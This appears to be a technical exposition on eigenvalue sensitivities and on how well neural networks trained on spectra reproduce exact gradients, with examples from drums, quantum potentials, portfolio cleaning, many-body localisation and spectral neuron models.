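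We can check Hadamard's formula directly on a string of length L, the one-dimensional drum. Its eigenvalues are λₖ = k²π²/L², so their rate of change with length is −2k²π²/L³. The k-th pattern is √(2/L) sin(kπx/L), and its squared slope at the end x = L is (2/L)(kπ/L)², or 2k²π²/L³. If that end moves outwards by dL, Hadamard's formula gives a change of −2k²π²/L³ × dL, which matches the direct calculation. For L = 1 and k = 1, lengthening the string by 0.01 gives a predicted change of −0.197 and an actual change of −0.194. The third eigenvalue is nine times as sensitive as the first, but it is also nine times as large, so the percentage change is the same.

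On a square drum of side 1, the lowest pattern is 2 sin(πx) sin(πy). Along the side x = 0, its squared slope is 4π² sin²(πy), which is zero at the corners and about 39.5 halfway between them. A map of the lowest eigenvalue's sensitivity around the rim therefore has four equal peaks, one at the middle of each side. A small outward bulge in the middle of a side lowers the tone, while the same bulge close to a corner has almost no effect.

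With a free edge, the sign of the sensitivity is no longer fixed. *Meshless Shape Optimization using Neural Networks and Partial Differential Equations on Graphs* (Martinet and Bungert, 2025) uses the free-edge version, in which the factor multiplying V·n is |∇uₖ|² − λₖuₖ². In a long free-edged rectangle, the lowest non-constant pattern is a half-wave from end to end. Halfway along each long side, u is zero and its slope is steepest, so a bulge there raises the eigenvalue. Near the ends of the same sides, a bulge lowers it. A rim map for a free-edged drum should therefore contain both signs, whereas a negative entry in the map of an energy level is an error.

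### Checks that need no eigenvector

Some properties of the true eigenvalues constrain their derivatives directly, which is useful when nobody has stored the eigenvectors along with the training data.

Adding a constant c to the potential everywhere adds c to every energy level, so on a grid, the sensitivities of each level to all the potential values must sum to 1. The squared-eigenvector formula satisfies this because the squares of a unit vector's entries sum to 1, as 0.916 and 0.084 do. Each sensitivity is therefore between 0 and 1. Ogure notes that the unit eigenvector differs from the usual continuous wave function by a factor of √Δx, where Δx is the grid spacing, so dividing the map by Δx recovers ψₖ(x)². With zero potential, the peaks of the rescaled map have height 1 on any grid.

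A map can pass the sum test and still be wrong. For example, a flat map with entries of 1/n on n grid points sums to 1, and so does the correct map of the wrong level. Checking for symmetry helps a little more when the potential is symmetric about the centre. Mirroring a potential leaves its energy levels unchanged, so every level's map must be symmetric too.

For a drum with a fixed edge, enlarging the shape by a factor t divides every eigenvalue by t². Near t = 1, an enlargement of 1% lowers each eigenvalue by about 2%. In Hadamard's formula an enlargement moves each edge point x outwards by an amount proportional to x·n, where x is measured from some fixed centre. This gives

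∫ (∂uₖ/∂n)² (x·n) ds = 2λₖ

For the string with its left end at 0, only the right end moves, and L × 2k²π²/L³ is indeed 2λₖ. The same test works on a network whose inputs are coefficients that all double when the drum doubles in size. Multiplying each coefficient by its derivative and adding the products should give −2λₖ. Martinet and Bungert also use the scaling rule. In the plane, they maximise the area times the eigenvalue, which does not depend on size, so they do not have to hold the area fixed. The derivative of that product under uniform enlargement must be zero.

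Moving the drum doesn't change its eigenvalues, so the squared slopes on opposite sides must balance. For the string, this means the two ends must have equal sensitivities.

These arguments determine the whole sensitivity map of the lowest eigenvalue for a disc. By symmetry, the squared slope is the same all round the rim, and the scaling rule fixes it at λ₁ divided by the area. For a disc of radius 1, λ₁ is about 5.78, so the squared slope is about 1.84. If the rim changes shape while the area stays the same, the outward and inward movements balance to first order. Because the sensitivity is constant, the first-order change in λ₁ is then zero. This agrees with the Faber-Krahn theorem, by which the disc has the smallest λ₁ of any shape with the same area, since the first-order change must be zero at a minimum.

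### Repeated and nearly repeated eigenvalues

All of this depends on the eigenvalue being simple. The diagonal matrix with entries s and −s has eigenvalues s and −s, which coincide when s = 0. Every nonzero vector is then an eigenvector, so the formula's sensitivities to the two diagonal entries could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½), depending on which eigenvector a solver returns. None of these is the derivative of the lower eigenvalue, −|s|, which has no derivative at s = 0 because its slope changes there from 1 to −1.

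Square drums have the same problem. Their second and third eigenvalues are both 5π², or about 49.3, for side 1. One vibration pattern has its two halves side by side, and the other has one half above the other. As the drum becomes slightly wider, the eigenvalue of the side-by-side pattern changes at a rate of −79.0 and that of the other at −19.7. When the eigenvalues are sorted by size, the second therefore has a slope of −19.7 if the drum is slightly narrower than a square and −79.0 if it is slightly wider. The third has a slope of −79.0 if the drum is narrower and −19.7 if it is wider.

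When a symmetric matrix depends smoothly enough on a single parameter, we can remove the kink by following each pattern through the crossing instead of sorting the eigenvalues. Greenbaum and colleagues credit this result to Rellich in the 1930s. But a network's input has many numbers, and this no longer works with two or more parameters. For example, the matrix with rows (s, c) and (c, −s) has eigenvalues √(s² + c²) and −√(s² + c²). Plotted over the plane of s and c, they form two cones that touch at their tips, and no way of labelling the eigenvalues makes them smooth at that point.

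Dabrowski proves that an arbitrarily small change near any chosen point of a drum's edge can make all of the drum's eigenvalues simple, meaning that none repeats. In one dimension, the energy levels of a particle between walls never coincide. Eigenvalues that nearly coincide are more common, and they affect the maps almost as badly. The table shows the same matrix with c fixed at 0.01, so that the eigenvalues come within 0.02 of each other but never meet.

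| s | Lower eigenvalue | Its sensitivities to the two diagonal entries | Upper eigenvalue | Its sensitivities to the two diagonal entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1005 | (0.998, 0.002) | 0.1005 | (0.002, 0.998) |
| 0 | −0.01 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.1 | −0.1005 | (0.002, 0.998) | 0.1005 | (0.998, 0.002) |

The eigenvalues are the same at both ends of the table, but the maps have swapped places. Ogure found such a swap by blending one potential into another and taking the maps from the trained network. With 75% of the second potential, the lowest level's map lay on the left and the next level's on the right. At 79% the two maps overlapped, and at 83% they had swapped sides. Two nearly identical potentials can therefore have very different correct maps for the same level, and an average over inputs on both sides of a near-crossing doesn't describe the map on either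 side.

Greenbaum and colleagues point out that studying the average of a cluster of eigenvalues avoids much of this difficulty. In the table, the two maps add up to (1, 1) in every row. For the square drum, the sum of the second and third eigenvalues changes at a rate of −98.7 on both sides of the crossing. Any combination that treats the clustered eigenvalues alike is smooth in this way, as long as the cluster stays clear of the other eigenvalues. When several eigenvalues come close together during shape design, Martinet and Bungert replace the one they are optimising with a "soft minimum", a weighted average that favours the lowest. For the pair s and −s, it equals −s × tanh(βs), which approaches −|s| as β grows.

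With β = 100, the soft minimum is never more than 0.003 away from −|s|, but its slope at s = 0 is zero, while the slope of −|s| is 1 just before that point and −1 just after it. A network built from smooth activation functions has to round off a kink similarly, so it can predict two nearly equal eigenvalues accurately and still have the wrong map for each. In such cases, it is fairer to compare the sum of the two maps with the exact sensitivity than to compare either map alone.

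## Do trained networks reproduce the exact sensitivities?

Ogure tested this by training a network on potentials and their ten lowest energy levels, then comparing the network's input gradients with the squared eigenvectors. The network received no eigenvectors during training, so any agreement had to come from the energies alone.

### The data and the network

Each potential is a list of 101 random values at points 0.02 apart. The values have a standard deviation of 100, and nearby values are correlated. With zero potential, the ten levels run from 1.23 to about 123, so potentials of this size change the spectrum greatly. Ogure used four correlation formulas to produce four families of potentials, from smooth to jagged. The last column of the table, calculated from those formulas, gives the typical gap between a value and the average of its two neighbours.

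| Family | How many times the curve can be differentiated | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Any number | 0.9 |
| Matérn 5/2 | Twice | 2.2 |
| Matérn 3/2 | Once | 5.3 |
| Exponential | Never | 32 |

For each family, Ogure generated training sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 potentials, and another 10,000 for validation. The network has about 4.9 million parameters. Its five main blocks combine convolutions, which respond to short stretches of the potential, with self-attention, which relates distant points to each other. The blocks also contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. After training on the largest Gaussian set, the network predicted the levels of new Gaussian potentials with an average error below 1%. The errors were larger for the rougher families.

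The largest training sets contain 5 million energies, about one per parameter, so the network might have memorised them. Two of Ogure's results are evidence against this. The error was not reliably smaller when a test potential closely resembled one in the training set. And a network trained on exponential potentials also predicted the levels of the three smoother families well, although the network trained on Gaussian potentials did poorly on rough ones.

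### Ogure's maps

The maps come from the network trained on 500,000 exponential potentials, so the error of less than 1% is for a different network. For training, Ogure multiplied both the potentials and the energies by 0.01. These factors cancel in the derivative, and Ogure plotted the derivatives without further scaling, so their heights can be compared directly with the squared eigenvectors.

For the two lowest levels and for higher ones, the maps had peaks in about the right places and the right number of nodes, the points where the eigenvector crosses zero. Some values were negative, which is wrong because the exact sensitivity is a square. But it is zero at a node, where even a slight error can make the value negative, so a few small negative values would not be alarming. Ogure called the general agreement excellent, but judged it by eye and gave no numerical score.

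The near-crossing test was harder. Ogure shifted two smooth potentials so that the lowest level of each was zero, then blended them. The two lowest predicted levels approached each other at a mixing value of about 0.8 without crossing. The maps of the two lowest levels exchanged places between 0.75 and 0.83.

Part of this exchange follows from accurate energies. As the mixing value increases, a predicted level changes at the rate

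s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s₁₀₁d₁₀₁

where the s values are the entries of the level's map and the d values are the differences between the two potentials. If the predicted levels are accurate all along the blend, this weighted sum must be roughly right on both sides of the near-crossing. But it is only one number, and very different maps can give the same sum. Ogure plotted only the network's maps for this test, without the exact ones, so the plots confirm the exchange but not the detailed shapes.

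Ogure also trained versions of the network with fewer blocks and versions without self-attention. Both changes increased the energy errors. Ogure did not compare the maps of these versions, so the experiment does not show whether different architectures have the same sensitivities.

Later work that scores such maps numerically is hard to find. The scores would be easy to compute, because the calculation that gives the energies also gives the eigenvectors. *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative error for networks that predict the solutions of physical equations, and it would work here too. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between the network's derivatives and the true ones, divided by the square root of the summed squares of the true ones, so a map of all zeros would score 100%. If the exact map on three points is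 (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and the network's map is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the relative error is about 12%, even though the network's map, like the exact one, has no negative entries and sums to 1.

Ogure's data also allow a check that doesn't require an eigenvector. The first and last of the 101 values lie on the walls and do not appear in the matrix, so the sensitivity to each should be zero.

### Why accurate energies do not guarantee accurate maps

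A ripple of height a and wavelength w changes a function's slope by up to 2πa/w, so for the same output error, a shorter wavelength causes a larger gradient error.

Accurate values do limit the error in the slope if the error curve can't bend sharply. Suppose the network's error stays between −ε and ε along some line of inputs, and the slope of the error changes at a rate of at most C. If the error has slope s at one point, its slope keeps the same sign for a distance of at least s/C on either side. Over that stretch the error changes by at least s²/C. It can't change by more than 2ε, so s is at most √(2εC). For an error of 0.01 × sin(1000x), C is 10,000 and the limit is about 14, while the actual slope reaches 10.

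This guarantee is hard to use in practice because C is usually unknown for a trained network, and ε has to hold for every input along the line, including inputs unlike any in the training data. The kernel model's derivative was noisy because its training data varied in only a few directions. According to *Density functionals from deep learning* (2016), the same limitation applies to conventional machine learning in general.

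Ogure's smooth family comes close to this situation. The exact map of a level has 99 entries that sum to 1, so the average entry is about 0.01. Suppose a network's map were wrong by +0.01 and −0.01 at alternate points, and by half as much at the two ends, for every potential. In a smooth Gaussian potential, neighbouring values are almost equal and the errors nearly cancel, so the predicted level would typically be wrong by only about 0.04. In a jagged exponential potential, it would be wrong by about 2. A 1% error on a level of 60 is 0.6, so the mistake would be hidden in the smooth family but not in the jagged one. A network trained only on smooth potentials could therefore predict their levels accurately with map errors as large as the average entry. This makes the network trained on jagged potentials a better choice for the maps, and may also explain why the network trained on Gaussian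 potentials did poorly on rough ones.

*Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization* (Costa, Scriva and colleagues, 2022) shows the practical effect of this gap between values and gradients. Its networks predict the kinetic energy of a particle in its lowest state from its density, which is the squared eigenfunction, so the derivative is with respect to the density, whereas Ogure's is with respect to the potential. To find the lowest state in a new potential, Costa and colleagues started from a guessed density and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that, according to the network's derivative, lowered the total energy.

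The study compared two standard convolutional networks with a modified design that averages the outputs of its parallel channels after each block. The dataset contained 150,000 random potentials, each sampled at 256 points. Accuracy was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

| Network | R² for exact densities | Result of 10,000 adjustments |
|---|---|---|
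| Standard, with max(0, ·) units | 0.99996 | Jagged densities, often with energies below the true minimum |
| Standard, with smooth units | 0.99991 | Unphysical densities |
| Averaging, 260 channels | 0.99967 | Accurate densities, with energies within a few tenths of a percent on average |

By these figures, the averaging network's typical error was 1.8% of the spread in the energies, about three times that of the best standard network. Yet only the averaging network was usable for the search, so choosing the network with the highest R² would have meant choosing one that failed. The standard network with smooth units also failed, which suggests that the kinks in max(0, ·) units were not the only cause of the failures.

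Another test by Costa and colleagues supports the argument about directions without data. They placed particles in narrow wells between hard walls, in a box so small that the densities were all similar. The instabilities returned, even with averaging, but disappeared in a larger box and in a small box whose ends were joined into a loop, both of which gave more varied densities.

### Training on derivatives

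One remedy is to train the network on derivatives as well as values. Researchers call this Sobolev training, after a way of measuring the distance between functions that also counts differences in their derivatives. For Ogure's network, the loss for one potential could be

Σₖ (fₖ − Eₖ)² + w Σₖ Σₘ (∂fₖ/∂vₘ − uₖₘ²)²

Here fₖ is the predicted level, Eₖ the true one, vₘ the potential at point m, and uₖₘ the entry of the unit eigenvector at that point. The weight w sets how much the derivatives count relative to the energies. Each potential has only ten energies, but its eigenvectors would supply 990 derivatives with almost no extra computation. Ogure left them out because the aim was to use only quantities that an experiment could measure. Including them should improve the maps, but the maps would no longer show what a network can learn from energies alone.

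In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) used derivative training on a network that finds the corners of a cube from a 41 × 41 pixel picture. The cube can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so its picture can change in six independent ways. Avrutskiy calculated how each motion changes the pixels and the corner positions, and trained the network to match the changes in the positions. The table shows the test errors as a percentage of the spread in the corner coordinates.

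| Weights in the network | Trained on values | Trained on values and first derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 1.04% | 0.17% |
| 1.5 million | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| 4 million | 0.43% | 0.075% |
| 12 million | 0.45% | 0.072% |

The errors fell by a factor of five or six, and Avrutskiy estimates that training took about six times as long. The full study, which also uses second derivatives, reports a 25-fold gain in accuracy for clean images. But the training fixed the slopes in only six directions, while a picture has 1,681 pixels, so the gains did not extend to the whole input gradient. After first-derivative training, the gradients with respect to the pixels still resembled those of an ordinary network, and a faint pattern added to the picture could cancel most of the improvement.

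To train the remaining directions, Avrutskiy had to choose a correct answer for pictures that show no possible cube, and used the cube whose picture is closest. Potentials don't have this problem because every list of values has true energy levels and derivatives, so Sobolev training could cover every input direction.

For many other problems, the derivatives are slow to compute. Yang, Lu and Mou (2026), in *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency*, note that the derivative in each direction usually requires an extra calculation about as long as solving the original equation. Preparing a training set can take hours to days and fill tens of gigabytes. Their method avoids this by differentiating the governing equation and penalising the network when its own derivatives don't satisfy the differentiated equation, checking only a few random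 directions at each training step. On five physical equations, it was about as accurate as training on stored derivatives, but it works only when the governing equation is known and can be differentiated.

Random directions would also work for energy levels. Let h be a list of random signs, +1 or −1, one for each point of the potential. The slope of level k along h should be the sum of uₖₘ²hₘ over all points m. Averaged over many random choices of h, the squared error in this slope equals the sum of the squared errors of all the map's entries. Training could therefore compare one slope per level and direction instead of the whole map.

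Yao and colleagues report that training on derivatives made networks' outputs and derivatives more accurate for three physical equations, over a range of training-set sizes. In one test, they used the networks to infer how easily a substance spreads through different parts of a material from measurements at scattered points. With only 512 training examples, the network trained on derivatives gave nearly the same answer as using the full equation.

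Another remedy, which needs no derivative data, is to project the gradient onto the directions in which the training data vary. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), a review, describes how researchers used this projection to remove noise from the derivatives of a simpler kind of model. The projection removes the part of the gradient that the data don't determine, but it also removes any real sensitivity in the discarded directions, so the resulting map can be smooth but incomplete.

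### The cost of a wrong gradient in design

Suppose a designer wants to lower an eigenvalue and takes a small step of fixed length in the direction opposite the network's gradient. The true eigenvalue falls only if the angle between the network's gradient and the true one is less than 90°. The cosine of that angle is the fraction of the best possible improvement that the step achieves, so at 60° it achieves half. If the network's gradient is wrong in many directions that have little effect on the predictions, the angle can be large even though the network's test error is small.

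A wrong gradient can also stop the search too early. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with the function x² + sin(kπx)/k for x between −1 and 1, as a stand-in for a network that approximates x². With k = 100, the approximation is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is 2x + π cos(100πx), which changes sign repeatedly across the interval. A search that starts at x = 1 and moves downhill in tiny steps stops at about 0.993, where x² is still 0.99, although its minimum is 0. Increasing k makes the values as accurate as one likes, but the slope is still wrong by up to π.

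Yao and colleagues also prove a bound for objectives that, like x², curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate everywhere. Within a region around the true optimum, any point where the network's objective has zero slope lies at a distance of at most

C(e₀ + e₁ + e₀e₁)

from that optimum. Here e₀ is the network's error in the output at that point, e₁ is its error in the derivative, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. Accurate outputs alone therefore do not make the bound small. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) gives a similar warning for shape design, where wrong derivatives can create false minima even if the original problem is well behaved.

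A search can also end at an input that the network rates as far better than it is. This is how Costa and colleagues got energies below the true minimum. The noisy derivatives led the search to densities unlike any in the training set, and the network assigned impossibly low energies to some of them.

Researchers already use network gradients to design materials with chosen eigenvalues. In *A POD-DeepONet Framework for Forward and Inverse Design of 2D Photonic Crystals*, Wang, Li and Lin (2026) train a network to predict which frequencies of light can travel through a material with a repeating pattern. They then train further networks to propose patterns with the desired frequencies, using gradients passed back through the first network. This greatly reduces the number of exact eigenvalue calculations. An exact calculation for the finished pattern would show whether its frequencies were wrong,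 but not whether a wrong gradient had led the search away from a better pattern. Comparing the first network's gradient with the exact sensitivity at several patterns proposed during training would help detect such errors.

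## Networks that take eigenvalues as input or compute them inside

The networks in the last section take an object and predict a property of it, usually its energy levels. Other networks take a sorted list of eigenvalues and predict something about the object they belong to. Zhao and Fogler's network, for example, draws a polygon from a hundred eigenvalues. The sensitivity map for such a network is a curve or bar chart that plots the derivative of the output with respect to each eigenvalue against that eigenvalue's rank in the list.

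### Sorting, scale and sums

An eigenvalue's rank is its position in a list, and the vibration at that position can change with the drum's shape. When a drum widens past a square shape, its second and third eigenvalues swap vibration patterns, so the sensitivity at rank 2 refers to a different vibration before and after the swap.

Suppose a network has a sensitivity of 5 at rank 2 and 1 at rank 3. As the drum widens towards a square, these two eigenvalues fall at rates of 19.7 and 79.0, so the output falls at 5 × 19.7 + 79.0 = 177.5. Just past the square, the two rates swap, and the output falls at 5 × 79.0 + 19.7 = 414.7. The output therefore has a kink as a function of the drum's width, even if the network is a smooth function of its inputs. The kink disappears only if the network is equally sensitive at both ranks.

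Scale matters because spectra often span several orders of magnitude. A change of 0.01 is trivial for an eigenvalue of 100 but doubles an eigenvalue of 0.01. For such spectra it makes more sense to ask how the output responds to a proportional change, which is the derivative with respect to log λ:

∂f/∂(ln λₖ) = λₖ × ∂f/∂λₖ

Many spectra also have a fixed sum. A correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of n quantities, has ones along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. Changing one eigenvalue therefore means changing at least one other.

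The table shows how these choices affect one function, f = ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + ln λ₃, for a correlation matrix with eigenvalues 0.02, 0.48 and 2.5.

| What changes | λ₁ = 0.02 | λ₂ = 0.48 | λ₃ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eigenvalue, per unit of λ | 50 | 2.08 | 0.4 |
| One eigenvalue, per unit of ln λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One eigenvalue, then an equal shift of all three to restore the sum, per unit of λ | 32.5 | −15.4 | −17.1 |
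| One eigenvalue, then a rescaling of all three to restore the sum, per unit of ln λ | 0.98 | 0.52 | −1.5 |

In the first row, the smallest eigenvalue looks 125 times as important as the largest, while in the second all three look equally important. For the plain sum λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, the raw derivatives would be equal and the logarithmic ones very unequal. In the last row, the sign for λ₃, the largest eigenvalue, has changed. If λ₃ rises by 1% and all three eigenvalues then shrink in proportion to restore the sum, f falls by about 0.015.

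The first two rows have another weakness. Adding 100 × (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ − 3) to f leaves its output unchanged for any real correlation matrix but raises every entry of the first row by 100. Training data can't rule out such an addition, so a trained network's raw map may contain an arbitrary amount of it. The last two rows are unaffected by any amount, so they are the safer choice whenever the sum of the eigenvalues is fixed.

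### Cleaning a covariance matrix

Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna (2025), in *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks*, train a network of this kind to divide money among n stocks so that the portfolio's value fluctuates as little as possible. The standard solution uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which weights each eigenvector by one over its eigenvalue, so errors in the small eigenvalues harm the result most. In an idealised case with normally distributed returns, estimating the matrix from T days of data multiplies the portfolio's variance by about 1/(1 − n/T). With 1,200 days, the factor is 1.33 for 300 stocks and 6 for 1,000.

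"Cleaning" the correlation matrix means keeping its estimated eigenvectors and replacing its eigenvalues with better estimates. The network's cleaning module reads the sorted eigenvalues once in each direction, carrying a memory from rank to rank, and returns a cleaned inverse eigenvalue for each rank. It uses the same 34,433 parameters for any number of eigenvalues, so Bongiorno and colleagues could train it on random groups of 50 to 350 US stocks and use it on 1,000. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the resulting portfolios fluctuated less than those of the best competing methods.

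Bongiorno and colleagues took 1,024 samples from the training data and plotted the standard deviation of the log eigenvalues at each rank for the raw eigenvalues, a leading statistical cleaning method and the network. The largest eigenvalues varied strongly from sample to sample in all three cases. In the bulk of the spectrum, the raw and statistically cleaned eigenvalues still varied substantially, while the network's varied little, and by nearly the same amount at each rank. The network also narrowed the bulk's range from about a factor of ten to about a factor of three. The researchers conclude that the network's bulk eigenvalues are effectively insensitive to the input data, while the network still responds to the extremes. This agrees with an earlier finding that a fixed set of eigenvalues, the same for all stocks and periods, makes better portfolios than more elaborate estimates.

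Their plot is often just what an investor needs, but it shows variation across data, not a gradient. An output's spread depends on both its slopes and how much its inputs vary. For example, an output with a slope of 1 with respect to an input that varies by 0.05 has a spread of 0.05. An output with a slope of 0.1 with respect to an input that varies by 2 has a spread of 0.2, which is four times as large even though the output is a tenth as sensitive. The spread can even be zero when the output depends on its inputs. If an output equals the difference between two log eigenvalues that always rise and fall by the same amount, it never varies in the data, although its gradient is (1, −1). A large spread at the top of the spectrum also doesn't show which input eigenvalues cause it.

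Conversely, a gradient can miss variation that the spread across samples captures. If an output jumps between two flat levels, its gradient is zero at almost every sample, but its spread is large. The gradient also doesn't show whether a change that strongly affects the output ever occurs in real markets.

Part of the plateau may come from how the module scales its outputs. It normalises the cleaned inverse eigenvalues to sum to n, which removes any change that multiplies them all by the same factor. The small eigenvalues have the largest inverses and dominate this sum, so the normalisation constrains the bulk more than the top. This doesn't affect the portfolio, which depends only on ratios between the eigenvalues, but it makes the bulk look steadier than it would in the network's unscaled outputs. Logarithmic gradients at the same 1,024 samples, arranged in a grid of output rank against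 input rank, would help distinguish these explanations. For 350 stocks, each grid would take 350 backward passes.

### Classifying quantum phases from a spectrum

Schindler, Regnault and Neupert (2017), in *Probing many-body localization with neural networks*, used a different method to find out what a network had learned from spectra. They studied a chain of quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets, in a random magnetic field. In a weak field the chain thermalises, meaning each part settles as if the rest were a heat bath, while in a strong field it is "many-body localised" and keeps a partial memory of its initial state indefinitely.

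The network classifies a state of the chain as thermal or localised from its entanglement spectrum. To calculate this spectrum, the researchers cut the chain in two and computed the density matrix of one part, whose eigenvalues are probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. The entanglement spectrum is the list of −ln pⱼ. In a localised state one probability is close to 1 and the rest fall off steeply, while in a thermal state many are of similar size. Because the encoding takes logarithms, a fall in probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises an input by 2.3, and so does a fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷.

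Schindler and colleagues trained the network, which has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, on very weak and very strong fields. It classified every test spectrum from those two regimes correctly. To find out how, they used a technique known as "dreaming", which changes the input instead of the weights:

1. Start from a real spectrum on which the network is undecided, with a confidence between 40% and 60%.
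2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the input, of the gap between the network's answer and a chosen answer, such as "localised".
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that reduces the gap, keeping the probabilities non-negative and the list in order.
4. Repeat 200,000 times.

They averaged the results over 40 separately trained networks. The spectra optimised towards "localised" rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot, which matches the power law that physicists had found in real localised states, but the overall size of the values was wrong. The researchers explain that the network only had to tell the two phases apart, not describe either. The procedure may also have contributed, because the inputs were only part of a full spectrum. The researchers therefore did not require the probabilities to sum to 1, so the optimisation could multiply them all by a common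 factor.

Each step of dreaming uses an input gradient, but the end result answers a different question. The gradient at one spectrum shows which small changes would make the network more confident there. Dreaming follows such changes a long way and produces an example that the network firmly assigns to one phase. This can reveal a pattern across the whole spectrum, such as the straight line, that would be hard to recognise in a row of slopes. It also avoids a problem with gradients of confidence. For a two-way classifier, the slope of the confidence p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only 0.001 at 99.9%. A map of a confidently classified spectrum can look almost blank although the network depends on it heavily. (Taking the gradient of the score before its conversion to a confidence solves this too.)

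The optimised spectrum always increases from left to right because the researchers imposed that order, so only the shape of the increase is evidence about the network. An input that the network ignores stays near its starting value unless the ordering rule moves it. Since the starting points were real spectra, such an input may look realistic only because of where it started, whereas its gradient would be zero.

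In the same study, the scale of the input strongly affected what the network learned. When Schindler and colleagues trained the network on the probabilities instead of their logarithms, it again classified every test spectrum correctly, but its weights showed that it used only the first few entries. It was in effect using the "Schmidt gap", the difference between the two largest probabilities, which is near 0 for thermal states and near 1 for localised ones. Most later probabilities are so small that they can hardly affect a network unless their weights are huge, and the training penalised large weights. Perfect test accuracy did not guarantee that the two encodings gave the same boundary between the phases, which differed when the researchers dropped either this penalty or a term that rewarded confident answers for intermediate fields.

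Repeated eigenvalues cause a problem for such inputs. Beetar, Murugan and Rosa (2021), in *Neural Networks as Universal Probes of Many-Body Localization in Quantum Graphs*, trained a similar network on the chain and applied it without retraining to spins connected in other ways. In one arrangement, a central spin interacts with all the others, and some energy levels coincide in very weak fields. The classifier became uncertain in small patches there. Beetar and colleagues point out that coinciding levels have no natural order, which leaves the entanglement spectrum ill-defined. A solver may also return any mixture of the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, and each mixture has its own entanglement spectrum. Even a perfect sensitivity map would then describe an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors.

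### Models built from an eigenvalue

An eigenvalue can also be part of the model itself. Shtoff (2026), in *The Spectral Neuron*, studies models of the form

f(x) = λₖ(A₀ + x₁A₁ + … + xₙAₙ)

The inputs x₁ to xₙ are ordinary numbers, such as the age and mileage of a car, and training finds the symmetric matrices A₀ to Aₙ. The model multiplies each of A₁ to Aₙ by its input, adds the results to A₀, and returns the k-th smallest eigenvalue of the total. It is a special case of the framework that *Parametric Matrix Models* (Cook, Jammooa and colleagues, 2024) introduced for problems in physics.

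The formula for the derivative of an eigenvalue gives the input gradient directly. If the eigenvalue is simple and u is its unit eigenvector, then

∂f/∂xᵢ = uᵀAᵢu

For any vector u of length 1, the magnitude of uᵀAᵢu is at most the size of Aᵢ, which is the largest factor by which Aᵢ stretches any vector. This size therefore bounds the sensitivity to xᵢ at every input, so changing xᵢ by any amount d, however large, changes the output by at most |d| times the size of Aᵢ.

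In Ogure's energy-level problem, the matrices are known. The inputs are the values of the potential, and each Aᵢ has a single 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the bound is 1. In Shtoff's models, the matrices are learned in training, so the formula gives the exact derivative of the model, which may differ from the derivative of the quantity the model is meant to predict.

The local sensitivity and the global bound can conflict. For example, let f be the larger eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (x₁ + 0.5x₂, 1) and (1, −x₁ + 0.5x₂), so f = √(x₁² + 1) + 0.5x₂.

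| Input, with x₂ = 0 | Output | Sensitivity to x₁ | Sensitivity to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 3 | 3.162 | 0.949 | 0.5 |
| Bound for every input | | 1 | 0.5 |

At x₁ = 0 the gradient suggests that x₁ doesn't matter, yet raising it to 3 more than triples the output. Readers can tell from the bound that this might happen, but not from any single sensitivity map. But a bound can be far too high, as Shtoff acknowledges. If A₀ is diagonal with entries 0 and 1,000, and A₁ is diagonal with entries 0 and 10, the smaller eigenvalue is 0 for every x₁ above −100. The sensitivity there is zero, while the bound is 10. Like any sensitivity, the bounds also depend on the units of the inputs.

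If Aᵢ has no negative eigenvalues, uᵀAᵢu is never negative, which guarantees that the output never falls as xᵢ rises. Shtoff suggests using this to predict the chance of winning an auction, which should not fall as the bid rises. A separate neural network would turn the other facts about the auction into two matrices, A and B, and the model would return an eigenvalue of A + bid × B. The guarantee and the bound would then cover only the bid. Sensitivities to the other inputs would have to come from ordinary backpropagation through the separate network.

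When eigenvalues coincide, there is no longer a single gradient, but the sensitivity can still be bounded locally. Shtoff uses the size of VᵀAᵢV as the bound, where the columns of V are the matching unit eigenvectors. This never exceeds the size of Aᵢ. Nearly equal eigenvalues are still a problem. All the sensitivities are computed from the matrix uuᵀ, and a classical theorem of Davis and Kahan shows that a change of size d in the original matrix changes uuᵀ by at most 2d divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. For d = 0.1 and a gap of 2, this limit is 0.1. For a gap of 0.02 it is 10, which is uninformative because uuᵀ can never change by more than 1. Shtoff chooses the starting matrices to keep the gap at ½ or more for typical inputs, but nothing maintains that gap during training.

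The individual entries of the matrices mean much less than the matrices' overall sizes, because rotating all the matrices in the same way changes the entries but not the predictions, gradients or bounds. *Interpreting eigenvalue models* offers an interpretation that such rotations don't affect, a game between two players. The first player rules out k − 1 directions, and the second picks a unit vector u at right angles to all of them. The first wants to make uᵀAu as large as possible, where A is the summed matrix, and the second wants to make it as small as possible. If both play optimally, the result is λₖ. When k = 1, the first player rules out nothing, and the second minimizes uᵀAu over all unit vectors.

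The functions such a model can express depend on k. The smallest eigenvalue can only produce functions that never curve upwards, and the largest only functions that never curve downwards. Cook and colleagues proved that, with large enough matrices, an eigenvalue in between can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Shtoff found that larger matrices gave better predictions in tests on advertising and particle-physics data, but doesn't claim to match the best existing methods.

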